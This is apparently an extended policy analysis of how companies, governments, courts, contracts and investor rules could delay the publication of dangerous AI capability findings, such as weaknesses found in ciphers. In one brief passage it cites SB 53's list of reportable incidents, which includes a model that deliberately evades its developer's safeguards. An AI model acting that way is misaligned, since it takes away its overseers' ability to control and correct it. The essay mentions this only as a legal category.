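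| To whom | The company's own board | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public gets the summary | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the public gets the summaries | The European Commission's AI Office |
| By when | No deadline for reports | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the summary by release | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; the risk report normally by release |
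| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can publication be delayed? | The accord does not cover this | The company may redact dangerous details | The company may redact dangerous details | The company may leave out sensitive details |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

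A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe the EU €600 million in fines, but only $1 million to California for a single violation. If a week's lead over a rival is worth tens of millions of dollars, the Californian fine alone will not deter the company.

### A duty to report is not a power to embargo

These laws leave out discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models and which are not known to have harmed anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that companies must report. These involve actual harm or a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, so a newly discovered capability doesn't qualify.

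Large developers also send California their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, these are due every three months. An assessment might mention a weakness in a cipher, but only if the company thinks its internal use of the model could lead to a catastrophe. New York's law had not taken effect. In the EU, a company must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has passed a computing threshold, but it doesn't have to describe what the model has discovered. The full risk report is due around the time of release, so a company can postpone the report by keeping the model to itself.

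So the companies could probably have kept the findings from all these authorities without breaking the reporting rules. They say they told the US government promptly, but none of these laws required them to.

Even after receiving a full incident report, California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to delay an announcement. It can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That list does not include software vendors or companies that synthesise DNA, although they may be the defenders who most need to know.

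The office must also keep some information confidential. California's *SB 53, Artificial Intelligence Models* exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' warnings from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with identifying details removed, so the public will learn roughly what kinds of incident occurred but may not be able to tell which company was responsible.

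The summary of risk tests, by contrast, is public and has a deadline. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* notes that developers must publish it before they release or modify a frontier model. In this respect it works like a trial registry, not an embargo. A company may redact details to protect public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

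During an embargo, SB 53 also lets a company stay silent about a danger but prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew of such a risk could break the law by telling a reporter "our tests found nothing serious," but it could safely say "we do not comment on unreleased models."

If a model poses a serious risk, the European Commission can go further and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. This would stop people there from using the model legally, but the company's researchers could still publish a paper about what it can do.

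### Early access for the government

The US government's main arrangement for seeing models before release comes from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026. The NSA's director uses secret tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to be "covered". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer choose together.

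An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even the shorter period delays the partners who are supposed to use the AI model for defence. In Landolt and colleagues' model, attackers finish first when both sides have the new AI model. If defenders lose 30 days at the start, the delay is worthwhile only if attackers lose at least as much time.

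The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar coordinator for dangerous capabilities in general, but the clearing house handles only software flaws, so a model that could help people make a pathogen would need another channel.

Participation is voluntary. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the draft and the final order excluded one.

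Practice may be stricter than the text. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the current approach. A company that sells to the government, or needs its permission to export, has good reason to treat a request as an order. Outsiders cannot easily check how the system works because the framework is confidential. In September, 28 organisations as different as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories.

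Congress is considering three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, though an earlier Senate draft would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed such an override without a federal reporting duty, officials could know less than they do now.

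A power to block models would help less against a dangerous method than against a dangerous product, because a researcher can describe a method in a few pages without releasing any model.

### Secrecy orders, classification and export licences

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest to giving the government direct power to embargo research. If officials decide that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Anyone who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

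The Act is limited because an order depends on a patent application. George Davida received an order because his university had applied for a patent on his device. An AI company that finds an attack on a cipher does not need to patent it, and US law does not allow patents on pure mathematics.

Officials can also classify information, but generally only if the government owns, produces or controls it, so they cannot simply classify a company's private discovery. Once the company shares the discovery with the NSA, the agency can classify its own analysis of it and any further work it pays the company to do.

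The government has much more control over people who hold security clearances, because they sign agreements to protect what they learn. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published it without submitting it for review as he had promised. The government did not allege that the book contained classified information. If the NSA required clearances for sensitive cryptography research, company employees could be bound by similar agreements.

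Nuclear weapons are an exception to the usual rules. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". A private laboratory whose model produced a bomb design could therefore possess restricted information even if it had never dealt with the government. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from testing models for this capability or reporting it.

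Export controls can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, or even to share it with a foreign colleague in the United States. Violators can face up to 20 years in prison. But the main US rules generally do not cover published information or basic research that scientists intend to publish. They therefore restrict a private e-mail to one foreign expert more than a published paper. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it also exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

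Other countries can set different limits. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export permit before he sent his bird flu paper to an American journal.

### Courts and prior restraint

When no specific secrecy law applies, a US official can ask a court to forbid publication. Such an order is hard to get because the First Amendment protects speech, and the Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

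The government had more success in March 1979, when Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked this out from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act and reasoned that a mistaken ban would harm the magazine's rights, whereas a mistaken publication could contribute to nuclear war. He chose to risk the mistake that could still be corrected, which is also the reasoning behind Ovadya and Whittlestone's access ratchet.

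In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had independently reached similar conclusions. This led the government to drop its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article. The order had lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

The publicity probably caused the secret to come out sooner. The lawsuit prompted Hansen and others to look for the answer, much as Kaminsky's announcement prompted experts to look for the flaw in DNS. A government that sued to suppress an AI result would have to confirm that the result exists and matters.

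Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. Four years later, two of three appeal judges ruled in his favour. They held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide for prompt court review. The full appeal court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

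These cases suggest that an AI embargo would survive in an American court only if Congress defined the dangerous information narrowly and set a short deadline, after which officials would have to persuade a judge or let the researcher publish. Even then, the government would have a stronger case for restricting a method of building weapons than for restricting the fact that a model had found one. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. They might treat weights as a working machine, which would make them easier to restrict than a paper.

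Officials cannot avoid these limits by calling an order a request. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent booksellers' suppliers lists of "objectionable" titles and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission had no power to ban a book, but its notices carried an implied threat of prosecution. An AI company could argue the same about a requested pause it felt unable to refuse. Such requests may work because the company would have to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs.

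### Contracts and early access

A company does not face these constitutional limits when it makes secrecy a condition of access. Before letting an outside evaluator test an unreleased model, it can require the evaluator to agree to publish nothing before a certain date. If the evaluator breaks the agreement, the company can sue or refuse access to the next model. Losing access is probably the more serious threat for a small organisation whose work depends on it, as it is for reporters who depend on journals.

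The contract also determines who controls the evidence afterwards. Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative, but METR could say so publicly, which a worse contract could forbid. A better contract would set an end date, let the evaluator publish if the company has not responded by then, and allow confidential warnings to defenders throughout.

Developers can enforce conditions on early access to a model by withdrawing it, as Anthropic could do with Claude Mythos Preview if a Project Glasswing member misused it. The government can also accept conditions in return for access. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to share early models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The developer still chooses the release date, so this arrangement gives officials advance warning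 more than the power to block a release.

Companies can also share dangerous findings with each other. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The group could exclude a member that leaked this information, but it has no authority over non-members, and members can still announce their own results at any time.

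### When rivals agree on a date

An agreement among competitors to wait can look like a cartel. US competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, including by agreeing to install it only on a uniform date. The companies settled the case without a trial.

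AI companies that agreed to delay a product until all of them were ready would be in a similar position. An agreement not to publish an attack on a cipher for 90 days is easier to defend, because it protects the public and leaves the companies free to compete on everything else. An agreement to delay headline results is harder to defend, because sharing attention fairly at a mathematics contest is a courtesy, and a court might not accept that as a reason for rivals to coordinate their publicity. But a customer would find it harder to show a loss from a one-week delay in announcing a contest score.

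An embargo is safest when the companies don't negotiate with each other. An outside body, such as the organisers of the Mathematical Olympiad, can announce a date and ask each company separately to accept it. The rules should cover only the dangerous details or the embargoed result, and nobody should discuss prices or product launches. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object.

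In 2014 US officials said that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise competition concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added a legal exemption. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would extend that law to 2035. The law's exemption is well suited to information about software flaws, but it would not clearly cover information about a model's ability to design a toxin. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a limited exemption for sharing AI safety information, and Congress could write one that includes release dates.

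### Results that move share prices

An embargo can also conflict with a company's duties to investors. Under US law, a listed company can usually stay silent about an important discovery unless a specific rule requires disclosure or its silence would make an earlier statement misleading. The rules are stricter when a company sells new shares, because buyers can sue if the sale documents leave out important facts they should have included. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in 2026. An investor might well want to know that a company's model had weakened some of the internet's cryptography, or that the government had asked the company to stop a line of research.

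In the EU, by contrast, a listed company must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible. It can delay only under certain conditions, including that it can keep the information confidential. If the news leaks, the company has to publish at once. This could force it to confirm a dangerous result just when rumours have made attackers curious about it.

US rules on disclosing cyberattacks are a better model. A listed company normally has four business days to disclose an attack after deciding that it matters to investors. If the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, the company can wait up to 30 days longer. The attorney general can extend this by another 30 days and, in extraordinary cases, by a final 60. Any delay beyond those 120 days needs a separate order from the securities regulator. Disclosure is the default,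 an official outside the company decides whether to delay it, and each extension needs a new finding. A law on dangerous AI capabilities could copy this design, although 120 days would be too short to replace a cipher.

Trading on an embargoed result may be illegal, even when the shares are in another company. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading after he learned that his employer, a drug company, was about to be sold and bought options in a similar company. An engineer who was briefed on the cryptographic findings and bought shares in cybersecurity firms could face the same accusation. Sales of Bitcoin would be harder to prosecute, because US regulators generally treat it as a commodity and the rules on inside information about commodities are narrower. An embargo holder can reduce the risk by keeping a list of everyone it briefs and asking them not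 to trade.

### Employees who think the secret is dangerous

The law limits a company's power to silence employees by contract. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. They can warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Outside contractors, who may be running the tests, do not get the same protection.

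US securities rules separately forbid companies from stopping anyone who wants to report possible violations to the regulator, even if that person has signed a confidentiality agreement. This helps employees more when a company has misled investors than when it has been truthful but is taking a risk they think is unacceptable.

These laws protect warnings to officials much better than warnings to the public. That is a reasonable compromise for a dangerous method, since a regulator can act on a confidential report without helping attackers. But it works badly if the regulator itself holds the embargo. An employee who thinks the NSA is keeping a weakness secret in order to exploit it would gain little by reporting this to the NSA. A good embargo would let employees go to a second authority with clearances but no interest in using the weakness, such as an inspector general or a congressional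 committee.

### Foreign laboratories, open weights and independent researchers

Most of these tools work best on a large American company that keeps its models on its own servers, and have much less effect on others who might reach the same result.

| Tool | Foreign laboratory | Open-weight developer | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state reporting laws | May apply if it does business in the state, but hard to enforce | Apply if it is large enough | Do not apply |
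| EU AI Act | Can close the EU market to it | Applies to the most capable models, but cannot recall copies | Rarely applies |
| US court orders and secrecy laws | Little effect abroad | Could work before release, but not after | Could work in narrow cases |
| Export controls | Can limit its access to chips and closed technology | Generally exempt published weights | Generally exempt published research |
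| Contracts and early access | Bind it only if it signs | Can bind partners before release | Bind only people who accept the terms |

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, any useful restriction has to come before publication. Afterwards, the Commission could fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model, but people who had downloaded the weights would still have their copies.

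An embargo is hard to apply to independent researchers because they are hard to identify. Nobody had an agreement with Halvar Flake when he guessed the flaw in DNS, or with the graduates who rebuilt GPT-2. If a researcher uses a company's model, the company can close the account or block certain requests. If the researcher runs an open-weight model on rented computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company providing them could refuse to host a dangerous model. But the provider would first have to know what its customer was running, and the researcher might need the computers for only a few hours.

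A foreign laboratory's own government may have more control over it than any American agency does. China, for example, could extend its rules on reporting software flaws to AI results. But two governments that each embargo the same weakness may not know that the other has found it, and neither has to tell the other before it lifts the embargo or starts exploiting the weakness.
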